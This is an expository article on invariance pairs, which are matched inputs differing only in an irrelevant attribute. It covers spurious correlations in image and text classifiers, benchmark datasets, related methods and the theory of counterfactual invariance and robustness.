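# Invariance pairs: training models on matched inputs that differ only in an irrelevant attribute

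## Spurious attributes and why ordinary training picks them up

An invariance pair is two inputs to a machine-learning model that share the content that should determine the answer but differ in an attribute that should not affect it. For example, a pair for a bird classifier could be two images of the same bird, one with a lake behind it and one with a forest, and a pair for a chatbot could be the same question with and without a remark about the answer the user hopes for. A model that answers the two inputs differently is using the irrelevant attribute, and developers can train it to answer both the same way. Researchers have applied this method to image classifiers, language models, and reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. The method addresses a weakness in standard training that is easiest to see in image classification.

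### What ordinary training optimises

A classifier is a function that takes an input $x$, such as an image or a sentence, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, the parameters $\theta$. To set them, developers collect examples whose correct class, the label $y$, they already know, and choose a loss $\ell$, a number that grows as the classifier's output departs from the label. Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

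$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

Training with this formula can teach a network to use any property of the input that lowers the average, whether or not that property is the reason for the label. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low loss by separating green landscapes from beige ones. It then fails on a cow standing on a beach. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) cites medical models that relied on a hospital's tag on the radiograph instead of the pathology.

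A nuisance attribute is a property of the input that should not affect the answer. It is a spurious attribute if it also correlates with the label in the training data. The correlation is real in that data, but Arjovsky and colleagues call it spurious when we do not expect it to hold in future as it did in the past. That judgement requires knowledge of the task and the world, which no statistic computed on one pooled training set can supply. Relying on a spurious attribute can cause errors under distribution shift, when the inputs met in use follow a different distribution from the training examples. For example, identifying cows by the landscape works well as long as cows keep appearing in pastures.

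Average accuracy can hide the problem, so researchers divide the data into groups, one for each combination of label $y$ and spurious attribute $a$ (cow on grass, cow on sand and so on), and report the accuracy on the group where the model does worst:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{wg}}(f) = \min_{(a,\,y)} \; P\big(f(x) = y \,\big|\, a, y\big).$$

A model that relies on the background will have high average accuracy but low worst-group accuracy whenever few animals in the data appear against unusual backgrounds.

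### The test datasets

Most experiments with invariance pairs on images use a few datasets whose makers deliberately added the spurious attribute, or at least knew what it was.

**ColoredMNIST** is based on MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so the final label agrees with the digit's shape 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the final label in 80% of the images in one training set, 90% in another and only 10% in the test set. A network under ordinary training scored 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set, where random guessing would score 50%. A network trained the same way on greyscale copies scored 73.0% on the test set.

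Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced **Waterbirds** in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of each kind of bird appears on its matching background, which leaves 56 waterbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. After ordinary training, a ResNet-50, a common image network, had an average accuracy of 97.3% when each combination of bird and background was weighted by its share of the training data. Its accuracy on the worst combination was 60.0%.

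Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, added a harder version of Waterbirds, **Waterbirds-100**, in which bird and background match in every training image, so two of the four groups are absent from training. Surner and colleagues list 37.9% worst-group accuracy for ordinary training on this dataset.

**CelebA** is a set of celebrity portraits, usually used to train models to tell blond hair from dark. Gender is the spurious attribute, since only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. This correlation comes from the celebrities pictured, not from pasting images together. Sagawa and colleagues measured 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group.

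Li and colleagues (2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two spurious attributes, in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. The label is the type of car, urban or country, and both the background and an object placed beside the car correlate with it, which makes eight groups. The dataset is meant to test whether methods that reduce reliance on one attribute increase reliance on the other. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), each class has 4,000 training images, the background matches the car in 95% of them, and the car, background and object are added to each image as separate layers. In *GRIT*, Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025) used ordinary training to fit a classifier on the outputs of CLIP, a large pretrained image-and-text network that they left unchanged. The classifier's accuracy was 76.0% when only the object mismatched the car, 45.4% when only the background did, and 20.4% on the worst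 of the eight groups.

The problem also occurs with text. Sagawa and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the training sentences tended to use words such as "never" and "nothing" in the contradictions. The trained model scored 82.5% on average but 65.7% on its worst group.

### A toy ColoredMNIST

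Three numbers per image are enough to reproduce what happens on ColoredMNIST: the shape $s$, the colour $c$ and the label $y$, each $+1$ or $-1$ with both values equally common. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, so their correlation is $2 \times 0.75 - 1 = 0.5$. Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time (the average over the two training sets), so their correlation is 0.7. Shape and colour are independent given the label, so the correlation between them is $0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.35$.

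Fit a linear prediction $w_s s + w_c c$ by least squares, that is, by ordinary training with the squared error as the loss. The best weights solve

$$w_s + 0.35\,w_c = 0.5, \qquad 0.35\,w_s + w_c = 0.7,$$

which gives $w_s = 0.255/0.8775 \approx 0.29$ and $w_c = 0.525/0.8775 \approx 0.60$. The predicted class is the sign of $0.29\,s + 0.60\,c$. Since 0.60 is larger than 0.29, that sign is always the sign of $c$. Shape makes the output larger or smaller and never changes the class. Accuracy is therefore 85% in training, and at test, where colour agrees with the label one time in ten, it is 10%. The average squared error goes from 0.44 to 1.97, when a rule that outputs zero for every image would score 1.

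Shape and colour point to different labels in about a third of the training images, and in 65% of those the label matches the colour. Any method that predicts well on the training distribution therefore has to follow colour in those cases, including methods more sophisticated than least squares. The real network's scores roughly fit this explanation. It scored 87.4% in training, which is more than any rule based on shape and colour can achieve, so it had presumably memorised some individual images. It scored 17.1% at test, which means it occasionally followed shape instead of colour.

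Arjovsky and colleagues analyze a related case in which the label is a cause plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and a second feature is the label plus noise of variance 1. Least squares puts weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on the cause and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on the second feature, which is an effect of the label. With $\sigma^2 = 10$, these weights are 0.09 and 0.91. The input that tracks the label with less noise gets more weight, regardless of causal order. In ColoredMNIST, the flipped labels make shape a noisier predictor than color.

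### Why more of the same data does not help

The weights 0.29 and 0.60 came from exact correlations, equivalent to having unlimited training images. A hundred times as many digits, coloured in the same way, would only bring the fitted weights closer to those values. More data reduces the error due to a small sample, but that is not the source of the error here.

The Waterbirds-100 training set can be used to train a model to classify either the bird or the background. Petryk and colleagues kept the training images and labels and changed only the validation and test labels, so that the task became naming the background. An ordinary ResNet-50 then averaged 86.75% accuracy over the four groups, with 72.9% on the worst. Such images, however many there are, can't establish which task the developer intended, and the network learns whichever distinction is easier to extract. The scores suggest that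 the background is easier.

The ordinary Waterbirds training set contains a few counterexamples, but they help less than one would expect. Sagawa and colleagues found that the fully trained network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, yet misclassified 40% of the worst group at test time. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. Most likely, the network first sorts by background and then learns the exceptions one at a time, without generalizing from them.

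### What one recoloured digit adds

Recolouring a red digit from the toy dataset ($s = +1$, $c = +1$) green changes $c$ to $-1$ and leaves $s$ the same. The fitted model outputs $0.29 + 0.60 = 0.89$ for the original and $0.29 - 0.60 = -0.31$ for the copy. Shape cancels out when we subtract these outputs, so the gap of 1.20 is twice the weight on colour. Requiring the model to give both images the same output forces $w_c$ to be zero, and least squares then gives $w_s = 0.5$. That model is right 75% of the time in both training and test.

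The green copy did not need a label, and a label would have been a poor substitute for the pair. Among labelled training images with this shape and this colour, 65% carry the label that matches the colour, so on balance these apparent counterexamples support the wrong rule. The pair adds the fact, absent from the sample, that colour can change without changing the right answer. Bai and colleagues likewise use labels to identify what predicts the answer, and differences within pairs to identify which variation a predictor should ignore.

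Dropping colour to meet the requirement lowers training accuracy from 85% to 75%. If colours kept matching the labels in use as they did in training, the model would lose those ten points for no benefit. The toy model is also unusually easy to repair, because its nuisance is a single number that one pair exposes. A network spreads colour or background over many internal features, and a single pair may reveal only some of them.

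### What the alternatives ask for

Pairs are one of several ways to bring in outside knowledge. The alternatives differ mainly in what they require the developer to supply.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues studied, replaces the average loss with the loss of the group where it is highest. This requires knowing the group of every training example, which on CelebA means 162,770 gender annotations. When trained to convergence in the standard way, group DRO did no better on CelebA than ordinary training (both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%), because a network that fits every training image has almost no loss left in any group. With a much stronger penalty on the size of the parameters, it reached 86.7%, against 37.8% for ordinary training under the same penalty. It still reached 78.9% when lipstick annotations replaced the gender annotations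 and four irrelevant attributes were added, so the annotations can be somewhat wrong. However, group DRO cannot reduce the loss on a group that has no training examples, and Waterbirds-100 has two such groups.

Invariant risk minimisation (Arjovsky et al.) requires training data from several environments, meaning sources or conditions between which the spurious correlation varies in strength. It is designed to learn internal features for which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment. In the toy model, least squares fitted separately to the two ColoredMNIST training sets gives colour a weight of 0.49 in one and 0.71 in the other, whereas a model restricted to shape gives shape a weight of 0.5 in both. Pooling the data removes this evidence that colour's correlation with the label varies. On the real ColoredMNIST, the method reached 66.9% test accuracy with two training environments.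 The paper's guarantee for linear models is more demanding, because the number of environments it requires grows with the size of the representation.

Reweighting methods need less annotation. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains an ordinary model, then trains again with extra weight on the training examples the first model got wrong, in the hope that these are mostly exceptions to the spurious correlation. Surner and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy on CelebA as 81.1%, compared with 88.9% for group DRO, which uses group annotations. But if the correlation in the training data is perfect, there are no exceptions to upweight.

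Petryk and colleagues use CLIP to locate the pixels relevant to a phrase such as "a photo of a bird", and penalise the classifier for sensitivity to the other pixels. This works only where the irrelevant attribute occupies different pixels from the content.

Training on pairs requires no group annotations, no second environment and no exceptions in the training data. The number of pairs can also be small; Surner and colleagues often use fewer than 3% as many pairs as training examples. But someone has to name the nuisance attribute in advance and produce inputs in which it changes and the content does not. This is easy for the colour of a digit but much harder for the gender of a face, since hairstyle tends to change with gender.

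## What counts as an invariance pair

A digit and a recoloured copy of it clearly form an invariance pair, because colour doesn't change which digit it is. Other pairs are less clear, so an exact definition helps.

### The definition

Suppose that two things determine every input $x$: the content $c$, which fixes the correct answer, and everything else about the input, $n$. Write $x = g(c, n)$ for the process that produces the input and $y = h(c)$ for the correct answer. Two inputs $x$ and $x'$ are an invariance pair if

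$$x = g(c, n), \qquad x' = g(c, n'), \qquad n \neq n'.$$

The two inputs in an invariance pair have the same content and differ in at least one nuisance attribute. In *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching*, Gao and colleagues (2023) use a probabilistic version of this definition and call the result a semantic sharing pair. Surner and colleagues use a narrower definition that requires the differing attribute to be spurious. Under the broader definition, a pair that differs in an attribute unconnected with the label still counts, though training on it will probably change little.

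Since $y$ depends only on $c$, both members of an invariance pair have the same correct answer, but two inputs with the same correct answer don't always form an invariance pair. For example, a red 3 and a green 3 in different handwriting differ in pen strokes as well as colour. Surner and colleagues tested how much this matters on ColoredMNIST. Test accuracy was 72.8% with recoloured copies of the same digit, 67.2% with images that a network trained on greyscale digits placed close together, and 62.6% with random images of the same digit. They changed one training setting for the looser pairs, so the differences in accuracy may not be due to the pairing alone. Ordinary training reached only about 16%, so pairs that roughly fit the definition can still be useful.

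### The same images under another task

Two images of the same gull, one on a lake and one in a forest, are an invariance pair if the task is to name the bird. If the task is to name the background, the images have different correct answers, so they are not an invariance pair. A valid pair for that task would be an image of a gull and an image of a woodpecker on the same lake.

Surner and colleagues ran both versions, calling the background task Waterbirds-100-reverse. With 124 pairs suited to each task, worst-group accuracy was 86.3% for naming the bird and 86.7% for naming the background, compared with 37.9% and 62.7% in the results they list for ordinary training. The method worked about equally well in both directions, so it has no built-in preference for foreground objects, and all the information about which part of the image to ignore came from the choice of pairs.

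The list of permitted answers also affects what counts as content. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) discusses a photograph of a man holding a tench he has caught, from the large image collection ImageNet. "Tench" is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and "angler" is not, so only the fish counts as content. If someone added "angler" to the list, replacing the man with an empty riverbank would no longer produce an invariance pair.

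### Pairs valid for one class only

Many pairs share the evidence for some classes but not others. Suppose a photograph shows a giraffe with a zebra behind it, and we cut out the giraffe and paste it onto an empty plain. The new image keeps all the evidence for "giraffe" but loses the evidence for "zebra". Gao and colleagues therefore distinguish pairs that share content for every class from pairs that share it for one named class. They call the all-class pairs "unlabeled" and the one-class pairs "labeled". These terms are confusing because they don't refer to whether the original image has a label. Calling a pair all-class is the stronger claim, because it implies that the pair is also a valid one-class pair for each class.

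Gao and colleagues tested what happens when developers treat one-class pairs as all-class pairs. They used iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, with test images from cameras absent from training. They made a variant, iWildCam-N, by adding a small picture of a second animal to the background of every image, then paired each image with a copy in which the main animal appeared at another location. Adding the copies to the training data without using the pairing gave a score of 28.2 out of 100 (macro F1, which gives rare species the same weight as common ones). Four methods that matched the model's outputs or internal features for all classes did worse, scoring between 23.9 and 26.3. Three methods that matched only the evidence for the labelled animal scored between 28.3 and 29.8.

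Their explanation is that the all-class methods teach the model to disregard animals that the edit removed. The results with generic image distortions, such as rotation, fit this explanation. These distortions mostly leave the second animal in the picture, and the all-class methods lost at most 1.4 points with them, compared with as much as 4.3 with the pasted copies. The distinction should matter much less with only two classes. On Camelyon, a set of tissue images with or without a tumour, one of the all-class methods had the best score.

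### Similar things that are not invariance pairs

An image and a randomly augmented copy of it form an invariance pair only if the changes are irrelevant to the task. RandAugment, a common tool, randomly applies changes such as resizing, rotation and colour shifts. Rotating a photo of a duck on a lake keeps the lake in the picture, so the pair doesn't train the model to ignore the background. Colour shifts suit Camelyon, where the tissue stain varies between hospitals, but not a task like judging whether fruit is ripe, where colour matters. Gao and colleagues compared RandAugment pairs with pairs designed to vary each dataset's known nuisance attribute. Across five datasets, the average test score was 71.4 for ordinary training, 78.2 with the random pairs and 81.1 with the designed ones, even though on three of the datasets they made designed copies for only 5–10% of the training images.

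Contrastive learning also trains on matched inputs, usually without labels. The network learns to give similar internal features to two altered copies of one image (a positive pair) and different features to copies of different images. Two crops of a duck photograph are a typical positive pair, but if both contain water, a network can match them by detecting only the water. Surner and colleagues contrast this approach, which uses very many random changes to arrange all of a network's features, with their own, which uses a small set of pairs aimed at one attribute.

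An adversarial example is an input altered with a small amount of carefully chosen noise to fool a classifier, such as a duck photograph with an invisible pattern that makes the model output "landbird". The original and altered photographs have the same content, so they satisfy the definition of an invariance pair, with the noise as the nuisance attribute. But an attacker searches for noise that fools a particular model, whereas a developer uses knowledge of the task to choose an attribute such as background or colour, before there is any model to fool. The distinction is not sharp, and *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes its pairs, sentences that differ in an identity word, as a subset of adversarial examples.

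Developers train language models on preference pairs, which consist of two replies to the same request and a judgement about which is better. For example, one reply might give the correct date of a battle and the other an invented date. Gao and colleagues point out that preference pairs and invariance pairs both carry information about the desired behaviour that ordinary training data lacks. But unlike the replies in a preference pair, the two members of an invariance pair should get the same score.

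### Edits that change the answer

The opposite of an invariance pair is a pair in which a minimal edit changes the content and therefore the correct answer. Researchers call collections of such pairs counterfactually augmented data. The idea became popular around 2019, when Kaushik and colleagues asked crowdworkers to flip a text's label by changing as few words as possible. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives an example from the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The premise is that a woman's two children are eating pizza. "The two children are eating something" follows from it, but replacing "eating" with "drinking" makes the sentence contradict the premise.

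An invariance pair shows a model which attributes to ignore, while a label-changing edit shows it which ones to use. Joshi and He call the corresponding faults over-sensitivity, where the output changes when it shouldn't, and under-sensitivity, where it doesn't change when it should. A model that gives every input the same answer would pass any test made of invariance pairs but fail every test made of label-changing edits.

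Good edits can also teach a model to ignore spurious attributes, even if no one names them. In Joshi and He's linear model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The content features $x_r$ have mean $y\mu_r$ and the spurious features $x_s$ have mean $y\mu_s$, both with noise of variance 1. An ideal edit flips the label, leaves $x_s$ unchanged and shifts $x_r$ by $-2y\mu_r$, so that its mean becomes that of the opposite class. In the combined original and edited data, every value of $x_s$ appears once with each label, so $x_s$ doesn't predict the label and least squares gives it zero weight.

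The trouble comes when the editors change only some of the content. Split the content into $x_{r1}$, which they edit, and $x_{r2}$, which they don't. Then $x_{r2}$ also appears once with each label, just like $x_s$, and least squares discards it too. Let $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ have length 1, and let $a = \lVert\mu_{r1}\rVert^2$ be the share of the content's signal that the edits cover. Joshi and He measure error as the mean squared distance from the ideal model's output, on test data where $x_s$ carries no information. Solving for the least-squares weights gives

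$$\text{error without edits} = \frac{1}{6}, \qquad \text{error with partial edits} = \frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}.$$

If the edits cover a quarter of the signal, the error is 0.30, compared with 0.17 for no edits. Partial edits do worse than none whenever $a$ is below one half. Joshi and He put this threshold at about 0.767, which doesn't agree with this calculation, but narrow edits can do harm under either figure.

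Their experiments found the same effect in real text. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on 700 sentence pairs and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with the same model trained on 1,400 unedited examples. Training on edits that inserted words raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered accuracy on edits that involved negation from 69.3% to 55.0%. But on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, training on word replacements improved accuracy on all four other edit types they tested. When they included more types of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed, accuracy on a different dataset rose, which supports their view that the problem with the narrow collections was a lack of variety.

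Many crowdworkers produced contradictions by adding a negation, so negation words were even more strongly associated with contradiction in the edited data than in the original data. On a test set where negation was misleading, accuracy was 49.6% after training on edits and 57.5% after training on the same number of ordinary examples.

These results come from small models and human editors. According to *COFFEQA* (2026), researchers have since moved to trained editing models and then to prompted large language models, in some cases with another model to filter out bad edits. *SALAD* (2025) uses both kinds of example in training, contrasting each sentence with a label-changing edit by a language model and adding variants that keep the sentence's structure. Automation makes edits easy to produce, but their variety depends on the prompt. The *SALAD* prompt directs the language model to the kinds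 of word that most affect the label, and for sentence pairs the method only swaps "follows" and "contradicts", leaving out the neutral class. By Joshi and He's argument, this could again leave some content unedited.

### Attributes that matter only in context

Negation words also show a problem with how researchers use the word "spurious". In a follow-up paper, *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) define a feature's probability of necessity as how likely the correct label is to change if we replace the feature with something else that fits the sentence. This probability is close to zero for the director's name in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", but high for "not" in "the differential will not grow", because without that word nobody can tell what the label should be.

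Under the definition, a feature is a nuisance attribute only if it has a low probability of necessity. A model shouldn't conclude "contradiction" from the word "not" alone, but it needs the word to interpret the sentence, so a pair made by deleting it would teach the model to misread the sentence. Joshi and colleagues found that methods that erase a feature from a model's internal representation work for irrelevant features but significantly reduce performance for necessary ones.

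The probability also varies from sentence to sentence. A film title is usually irrelevant to whether a review is positive, but in a review that calls a film "on a similar level as Titanic", replacing Titanic with another title can change the verdict. Approving an attribute once therefore doesn't make it safe to swap everywhere.

### Who decides that an attribute is irrelevant

In the examples so far, almost everyone would agree on the answer once they understood the task. Bell and Wang looked at how researchers justify the judgement in general. They read 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found four grounds for objecting to a correlation, with some papers using more than one:

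| Ground for calling a correlation spurious | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| It will not hold on new data | 44% |
| It is not relevant to the task | 36% |
| Using it causes social or ethical harm | 28% |
| A human would not use it | 18% |

Only 4% relied on a causal definition. The grounds can conflict, and when they do, someone has to choose between them.

**Gender and hairstyle in portraits.** For the blond-hair task in CelebA, irrelevance is enough to justify ignoring gender, since a person's gender doesn't determine whether their hair is blond. Bell and Wang add that gender's status as a protected attribute is also a reason, although they doubt that the correlation between gender and blond hair does much harm. Editing the gender in a portrait tends to change the hairstyle too. This is acceptable here because hairstyle is also irrelevant to the task, so the pair remains valid as long as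 the hair colour stays the same. If the task were to recognise long hair, the same edit would often change the correct answer.

A deeper objection to such pairs comes from *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), which argues that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. If so, there may be no fact about what a portrait would look like with "only" the gender changed. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, likewise conclude that social categories mostly do not allow this kind of hypothetical change. Garg and colleagues' partial reply is that they change words in a text, not anyone's identity. Similarly, a developer does not need a theory of gender to specify which visible changes should leave the answer "blond" unchanged. That is enough to train a hair classifier, but it does not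 justify claiming that the model would have treated the person in the photograph the same way had she been a man.

**Dialect in a text rated for toxicity.** "She be working late" and "she usually works late" mean the same in different dialects of English, and a filter for abusive comments should treat them alike. The argument from harm is strong, because otherwise the filter penalises people for how they speak. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different demographic group. But some words are friendly in one community and insulting in another, so translating a comment between dialects can change how toxic it is.

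Garg and colleagues met the same difficulty with identity words. Their original classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%, which is plainly wrong. However, "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" should not get equal scores, because only the first is a common insult. They therefore tried enforcing agreement only on comments that human raters had marked as non-toxic, where a swap is less likely to change the right answer. This relies heavily on the raters' judgment, which is a weakness with dialect because raters who don't speak a dialect may misjudge it.

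The grounds also conflict here. As Bell and Wang note, comments that mention minority groups really are toxic more often, because those groups attract more abuse, and the correlation is stable. A developer who cares only about accuracy on new data has a reason to let the model use this correlation, while the reason to make the model ignore it is that using it harms people who innocently mention their own identity.

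**A stated profession in a medical question.** A user might ask a chatbot for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller, with or without the words "I'm a nurse". The dose is the same either way, so the profession is a nuisance attribute for that part of the answer. It is arguably relevant to the rest, since a nurse may want technical detail that would confuse a worried parent. As with the giraffe and the zebra, the pair is valid for one part of the output and not for another. Training the chatbot to give identical replies would remove a useful adjustment, so a developer who wants the dose to stay fixed should compare only the dose. With a drug that people misuse, the developer also has to decide whether an unverifiable claim should unlock information, a policy question on which clinicians and developers may disagree.

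## What a pair requires of a model, and when meeting it gives robustness

An invariance pair requires a model to give the same output for both of its members. If we extend this requirement from the pairs someone happens to have made to every pair that could exist, we get the property that Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, named counterfactual invariance. Write $Z$ for the nuisance attribute and $X(z)$ for the input that would have resulted if the attribute had taken the value $z$ and all else had stayed the same. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

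$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z',$$

except perhaps on inputs that have probability zero. For a bird classifier, this means that every single bird gets the same answer on water as it would have got on land.

### Agreement on average is weaker

A model can treat two backgrounds alike on average even if its prediction for every individual bird changes with the background. Suppose a classifier predicts "waterbird" when either the bird faces left or the background is water, but not both, and half the birds on each background face left.

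| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Bird faces left | landbird | waterbird |
| Bird faces right | waterbird | landbird |

In each column, half of the birds get the answer "waterbird", so the outputs have the same distribution on both backgrounds, but every bird's answer flips when its background changes. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) use a simpler version of this example, in which the output is the exclusive-or of the attribute and a fair coin flip, to show that equal distributions do not imply counterfactual invariance. They also prove that no form of statistical independence between output and attribute limits how many individual answers change.

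The overall rate of each answer does limit the disagreement rate, the share of pairs whose members receive different classes. This limit follows from their formulas for the simplest case. Suppose that a model flags the same fraction $q$ of inputs at either value of a two-valued attribute. Then as many answers must switch from yes to no as from no to yes, and neither group can exceed $q$ or $1-q$, so the disagreement rate can be anything from zero to $2\min(q, 1-q)$. For example, a toxicity filter that flags 5% of comments with either of two identity words might change its decision on up to 10% of them when the words are swapped. For a classifier that says yes half the time at either value, the upper limit is 100%, so equal rates don't restrict how many individual answers change.

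### What ordinary data can test

Ordinary datasets contain each input with only one value of the attribute. A dataset might include a photograph of a gull over a lake, but not one of the same gull at the same moment over a forest. Such data therefore allow only comparisons between groups of inputs, which is the weaker test. Veitch and colleagues worked out which groups to compare, and the answer depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input.

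When a model predicts how many readers will mark a product review as helpful, the text causes the label, because readers vote after reading. Suppose the nuisance attribute $Z$ is the review's sentiment, and book reviews are both more positive and more often marked as helpful than clothing reviews. Product type is then a common cause of sentiment and the label. Here, a counterfactually invariant predictor's outputs are independent of sentiment across all reviews, or $f(X) \perp Z$.

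When a model predicts a film's star rating from a review, the label causes the text, because the reviewer writes to explain an opinion already formed. Suppose the irrelevant attribute is the film's genre, and fans of romantic comedies rate generously. Even an invariant predictor will then give romantic comedies higher scores on average, since their true ratings are higher. Its outputs are independent of genre only among reviews with the same rating, written $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$.

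In the toy ColoredMNIST, shape and colour are both correlated with the label, so a rule that looks only at shape outputs $+1$ for 67.5% of the red digits and 32.5% of the green ones. Comparing the two colours overall would wrongly suggest that the rule uses colour. Comparing only digits with the same label avoids this mistake, since the rule outputs $+1$ for 75% of the digits labelled $+1$ in either colour.

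Veitch and colleagues tested whether these comparisons work as training signals. In clothing reviews, they attached a meaningless suffix to common words such as "the", with one of two suffixes appearing more often in reviews with low ratings. They could swap the suffixes exactly, so they could also check whether each prediction changed. With a penalty on output differences within each rating, which suits this causal direction, the share of reviews whose predicted label changed after a swap fell to 1.4%. With a penalty on overall differences, the share was 2.8% at best, and strong versions of that penalty badly damaged accuracy. On unaltered reviews where the label caused the text, the overall penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than training without a penalty did.

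So the group-level test can be useful in practice even though it guarantees nothing about individuals. A network that can lower its loss with simple rules probably rarely learns anything as contrived as the exclusive-or of background and direction. Fawkes and Evans also prove that, among discrete causal models that pass the test, the exactly invariant ones have measure zero. This seems less worrying than the lack of a limit on how many answers can change, because a model that changes even one answer in a million is not exactly invariant.

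Pairs avoid the problem because each one contains both $X(z)$ and $X(z')$, so a developer can compare $f(x)$ with $f(x')$. A single pair is enough to expose the exclusive-or classifier, and the comparison doesn't depend on whether the label causes the input. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but point out that counterfactual examples are hard to obtain for many kinds of text.

### From agreement to robustness

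A model that agrees on every pair may still be wrong about all of them, so we need an argument that connects agreement to accuracy. The most direct one is a theorem in *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching*. Gao and colleagues consider a source distribution, which supplies the training data, and a target distribution, which the model meets in use. The same process turns content and nuisance attributes into inputs in both. They measure error by the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. The theorem has five premises:

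- Content alone determines how likely each label is, in the same way in the source and the target.
- Different contents almost always produce different inputs, so the input reveals the content.
- All content that occurs in the target also occurs in the source.
- The model has the lowest possible loss on the source.
- The model gives the same output for both members of every possible invariance pair.

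The conclusion is that the model also has the lowest possible loss on the target.

The proof is short. If the model agrees on every pair, its output depends only on the content $c$, so we can write the probability it gives to label $y$ as $q(y \mid c)$. Averaging over everything else, the source loss becomes

$$L_s = -\sum_{c} P_s(c) \sum_{y} P(y \mid c)\, \log q(y \mid c).$$

The target loss is the same formula with $P_t(c)$ in place of $P_s(c)$. For any content $c$, the inner sum gives the lowest loss when $q(y \mid c) = P(y \mid c)$. A model with the lowest source loss achieves this for all content in the source, which includes all content in the target. Backgrounds appear in neither formula, so the result holds even if every cow in the target is on a beach.

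### Where the premises fail

**Minimising the source loss.** A model can agree on every pair without being accurate. A classifier that gives every image a 50% chance of showing a waterbird does this, and only the source loss rules it out. When Veitch and colleagues applied too strong a penalty on the sentence-pair task with the misleading negation words, their model returned the same class for every input, and its worst-group accuracy was zero. Language models may also give the same wrong answer to both prompts in a pair.

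**Recovering the content from the input.** Veitch and colleagues give an abstract example that can be recast as a medical scan. Suppose a shadow appears on the scan exactly when the patient has a disease and a technician has injected a dye. Disease and dye are independent, and each is present half the time. The dye should not affect the diagnosis. But a sick patient's scan shows a shadow with the dye and no shadow without it, so a model that agrees on this pair must give every scan the same diagnosis, which is right half the time. Diagnosing disease only when there is a shadow is right 75% of the time, and a shadow means disease however often technicians use the dye. The content can't be recovered from the input here because a scan without a shadow could come from a sick patient or a healthy one.

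Fawkes and Evans prove a more general version for discrete variables. In almost every causal model (all but a set of measure zero), the only counterfactually invariant predictors are those that ignore every variable the attribute affects. If it affects every variable, only constant predictors are invariant. This matters for fairness, where many researchers argue that sex or race influences nearly everything in a person's records. It is less of a problem for the image examples, because recoloured digits are among the exceptions. Changing the colour alters the pixels, but the shape can still be recovered from them. Fawkes and Evans give a similar exception, in which the attribute adds 2 to a number without changing whether it is odd or even.

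**Content that is new in the target.** A model trained on pairs of gulls and ducks on different backgrounds won't learn to recognise a penguin if no penguin appears in training. It may ignore the ice perfectly and still call the penguin a landbird. Changes in familiar content can matter too, because real models never reach the lowest possible loss. A classifier that is worse at ducks than at gulls will have a higher loss wherever ducks are more common. For linear classifiers on fixed features, Bai and colleagues give an upper limit on the target loss, which is the sum of the source loss, a term for changes in the distribution of the stable features, and a term for changes in the unstable ones. Training on pairs can reduce the last term, but it leaves the model exposed to changes in the stable features.

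**Agreement on every possible pair.** Developers have only a finite set of pairs, so Gao and colleagues replace this premise with equal outputs on $N$ given pairs. They note that the result depends on how well these pairs represent all the others. For example, pairs that exchange red and green do not directly constrain how a network treats blue digits. A large network might also memorise the pairs it has seen, as the Waterbirds network memorised its 56 exceptions.

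In their experiments on ImageNet-9, which has nine broad object classes, accuracy on test images with randomly chosen backgrounds rose with more pairs. It was 83.3% after ordinary training, 88.1% when 5% of the training images had a paired copy on a black background, and 90.4% when all of them did. For linear classifiers, Bai and colleagues bound the remaining error in terms of the number of pairs and the noise in them.

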